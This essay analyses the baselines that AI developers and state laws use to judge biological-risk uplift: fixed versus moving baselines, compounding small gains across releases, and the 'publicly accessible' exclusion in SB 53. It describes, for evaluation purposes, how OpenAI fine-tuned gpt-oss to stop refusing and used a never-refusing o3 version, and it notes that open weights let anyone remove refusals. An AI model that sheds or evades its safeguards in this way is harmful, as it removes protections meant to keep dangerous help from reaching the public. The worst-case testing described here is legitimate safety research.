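OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at this level.

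OpenAI also uses 2021 in its test for which dangers to track at all. The test has five criteria, which OpenAI credits partly to Meta's Frontier AI Framework. One is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021) and no frontier AI. OpenAI presumably chose 2021 because it precedes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. For a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with a 2024 baseline, so even one company can use more than one date.

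The words "unlimited access" matter as well, because they suggest a higher baseline than a trial with five-hour sessions can measure.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts models into tiers. Tier 2 repeats the 2021 baseline. Tier 1, the lowest, covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no year given. A model could fit both tiers if it offered little advantage over a 2026 search engine, with its AI answers, but a large one over the tools of 2021. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher tier, but the definitions don't require it.

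The examples in the tiers help somewhat. Tier 1 includes gathering public information within a field and giving step-by-step guidance. Tier 2 includes accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. So OpenAI is asking whether a person could find and use the information, as well as whether somebody has published it.

Choosing a fixed baseline year does not guarantee that anyone measures a model against it. In *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report on a 2025 model, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. This precaution was reasonable, but it means that nobody had established how far the model exceeded the 2021 baseline.

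The version of Anthropic's threshold that the Frontier Model Forum reproduced used the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline. People were already using ChatGPT by then, so it isn't clear whether those resources include chatbots. Company policies also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic revised one of its thresholds in the May 2026 update. Google's *Framework* for frontier safety, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), reached version 3.1 in April. To find the baseline a company applied to a particular model, a reader needs the version in force when the company released that model.

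Amazon's criteria give no date for the public tools to be used as a baseline. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as a gain over what someone could achieve with "other publicly available research or tools", such as ordinary internet searches, open literature and community forums. A rival company's chatbot is arguably a publicly available tool, so the baseline would change as new chatbots are released. In their own study, however, people without the model had a traditional search engine, so the baseline in practice included no AI.

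OpenAI used a moving baseline when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download.

| Source of the comparison | What the model is compared with | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
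| Anthropic's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduced it | Online resources of 2023 | Fixed |
| Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues | A traditional search engine | AI-free |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study, by Wallace and colleagues | Existing AI models | Moving |

### How small steps add up

If the baseline keeps moving, a developer can find that each release adds little even as the total increase grows large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of novices complete a difficult but harmless procedure without AI, and that each of five successive models multiplies the success rate by 1.3.

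| Best model available | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Multiple of the rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | 1.0 |
| First | 2.6% | 0.6 points | 1.3 |
| Second | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.4% | 1.0 point | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 5.7% | 1.3 points | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 7.4% | 1.7 points | 3.7 |

The last row follows from compounding:

2% × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 7.4%

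Out of 1,000 novices who attempt the procedure, 20 would succeed without AI and 74 with the fifth model. Yet a developer could release all five models while keeping a promise never to release one more than 1.5 times as helpful as the best existing model. Promising to keep the success rate below three times the rate without AI would allow only the first four.

The individual steps are also almost impossible to detect. A researcher would need about 9,800 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 2.6%, but only about 240 in each to detect the rise from 2% to 7.4%. The largest public laboratory trial so far had 153 participants. A developer who tests each model only against its predecessor will therefore usually find no significant difference, and could honestly report that result for five successive models.

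Choosing an earlier baseline may not be enough, because the whole rise in the table is 5.4 points, which would still fall short of a ten-point standard like the one Gupta and colleagues used. When few people succeed without AI, a developer needs to look at the ratio between the success rates as well as the difference, whatever year the comparison uses.

Real models won't improve by the same factor each time. If most novices fail at the bench because of clumsy technique, improvements in written advice may stop raising the success rate after two or three releases. A developer can only discover this by continuing to compare people using new models with people who have no AI.

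### The case for a moving baseline

Developers who prefer a moving baseline have a good argument. Withholding a model prevents harm only if people would have used it to do harm they could not do with another tool. Suppose novices can already download a model that lets 7% of them succeed, and a new open-weight model would raise that to 7.4%. Withholding the new model would prevent about 4 successes per 1,000 attempts. Compared with the AI-free rate of 2%, the same model would appear to add 54 successes per 1,000. Whichever baseline is used, withholding the model hurts the students and researchers who would have used it for ordinary work.

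A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as AI improves. Once most capable models are well above the tools of 2021, developers can no longer use that comparison to identify which new release would add to the existing risk. They can still use it to show that models of this strength need safeguards.

The argument holds only if the existing model is available. The five tests of availability apply to AI models as well as documents. A person must know the model exists, have the hardware or money to run it, and be able to get useful answers from it. A closed model that reliably refuses dangerous questions hasn't raised the baseline for those questions, even if it could answer them. An evaluator should therefore count what users can get from a rival's model, including by evading its safeguards.

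The argument also fails when several developers rely on it. If two companies are about to release equally capable open-weight models, each can correctly say that withholding its own would change almost nothing, because the other company will release one anyway. But if both companies withheld their models, neither model would be available.

OpenAI tries to allow for both views. Its threshold for dangerous capability stays fixed at 2021, but it may relax the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It sets three conditions:

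1. OpenAI must judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
3. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

This seems better than moving the threshold. A model that was High before the rival's release is still High afterwards, so OpenAI can't relax its safeguards by quietly reclassifying the model. The third condition is weaker than it looks, though, because it ties the minimum to the least careful competitor. If that competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with very modest ones, and would then have to rely on the first condition, which it judges for itself.

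### The gpt-oss comparison

Wallace and colleagues gave existing models more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases. Their reason was that a company can monitor people who use a closed model and change its safeguards later, but can do little once the weights are public. They therefore looked at "differential harm", the change in dangerous capability relative to existing technology.

OpenAI also assumed that a skilled and well-funded adversary would modify gpt-oss after release. To estimate the worst case, it trained a version of the model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology tests with the help of a web browser. It compared this version with o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

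| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form biology questions | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Significantly better |

The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on all the others. On further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

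The researchers didn't modify the three open-weight rivals or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The rivals' true worst case was probably higher than their scores, so gpt-oss's small lead may be an overestimate. However, the study used a version of o3 that never refused, to represent what an adversary might extract by getting around o3's safeguards. If those safeguards worked, ordinary users had nothing that helpful.

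The study also shows how quickly the baseline of public tools changes. SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because both came out after the analysis was complete.

All these scores come from models working alone, so they don't measure uplift for a novice or show how far the whole group exceeds the public web. In the five-release example, each release's developer would also see a small lead over the best open-weight model.

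For gpt-oss, the two kinds of comparison led to the same conclusion. The model appeared to be below the High threshold, and it added little to what people could already download. The harder case is an open-weight model that is above the threshold but barely better than one already available. OpenAI would have few effective safeguards for it, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals, as the OpenAI team did with gpt-oss.

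### The exclusion in three state laws

Legislators in three states have chosen a baseline that excludes AI tools and has no set date. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form."

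The New York and Illinois legislatures use the same words. Because the exclusion is in the present tense, a developer can presumably count a textbook published last month. Other foundation models never count as sources, however old, so the five-release problem should not arise within the definition.

The exclusion matters because several duties depend on the definition. California requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a model, and report any harm that results from such a risk. A developer who concludes that information is already public can leave it out of all three. The same definition helps determine which employee warnings get legal protection. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who sincerely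 misjudged what was public might therefore escape a penalty.

Legislators added the exclusion late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the week of the final votes, lists it among changes made to answer the bill's opponents. The analysis also cites the 2023 classroom exercise as evidence of biological risk. It does not mention that the exercise had no internet-only group for comparison, although the exclusion depends on that comparison.

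Summaries of the laws tend to omit the most important words. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes information accessible "from another source", which would include a rival's chatbot. The law firm Davis Polk shortens the New York version to information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", which also omits the requirement of similar form. A company that relied on either summary could exclude far more information than the statute allows.

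### One answer from twenty papers

A harmless example shows how much depends on "substantially similar form". A teacher asks a model how long to soften the root tips of twenty common plants in acid before squashing them on a slide. The timings are spread across twenty papers, one for each plant, and the model puts them in one table with the easiest plants first. The acts would never apply to this answer, because nothing about root tips could be a catastrophic risk, but the example makes the two possible readings easy to compare.

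If the exclusion is read item by item, it covers the answer. The statute refers to "information", and each timing, in minutes, is already public in a paper. Rearranging the numbers doesn't change them, and the word "substantially" allows for some difference in presentation. The legislative history somewhat supports this reading, because the amendment was meant to narrow the bill.

On a whole-answer reading, the exclusion doesn't cover the table, because no public source contains it and a teacher would have to find, obtain and read twenty papers to reproduce it. If it were enough for each fact to be public somewhere, the words "in a substantially similar form" would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. The committee's analysis describes the exclusion as covering information in substantially the same form as "a publicly available source". This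 also suggests a comparison with one document, but only weakly, because lawyers commonly read the singular in a statute as including the plural.

Both readings have awkward results. The item-by-item reading exempts aggregation, however much it helps a novice. US classification rules, by contrast, account for the fact that a collection can reveal more than its parts. The whole-answer reading could mean the exclusion rarely applies, since models compose most answers afresh and few will closely match an existing page. As a compromise, a regulator could ask whether the person in question could act on the public sources about as easily as on the model's answer. For the root tips, the regulator could give some teachers the table and others the web, and compare how long each group takes to make good slides.

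The wording leaves other cases open too:

- Several of the twenty papers may be behind a paywall. Anyone can buy them, but it isn't clear that this makes them "publicly accessible".
- Somebody may ask a chatbot for the same table and post the result on a website. The website is not a foundation model, although a foundation model wrote the page. If such pages count, each generation of models could raise the baseline for the next after all.
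- A teacher may send the model a photograph of a bad slide and ask what went wrong. The general advice is public, but the diagnosis of that slide isn't, so the exclusion may not reach this kind of help.

There doesn't yet appear to be a court ruling or official guidance on the phrase, though a regulator may have given developers a view in private. There has been little time for either, since California's act has applied only since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois.

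California's Department of Technology must review three of the act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them. New York may settle the question sooner because its law lets the regulator make rules. In Illinois, large developers must hire independent auditors each year from 2028. The auditors will see the unredacted documents, so they may be the first outsiders who can check what a developer left out on the grounds that it was already public.
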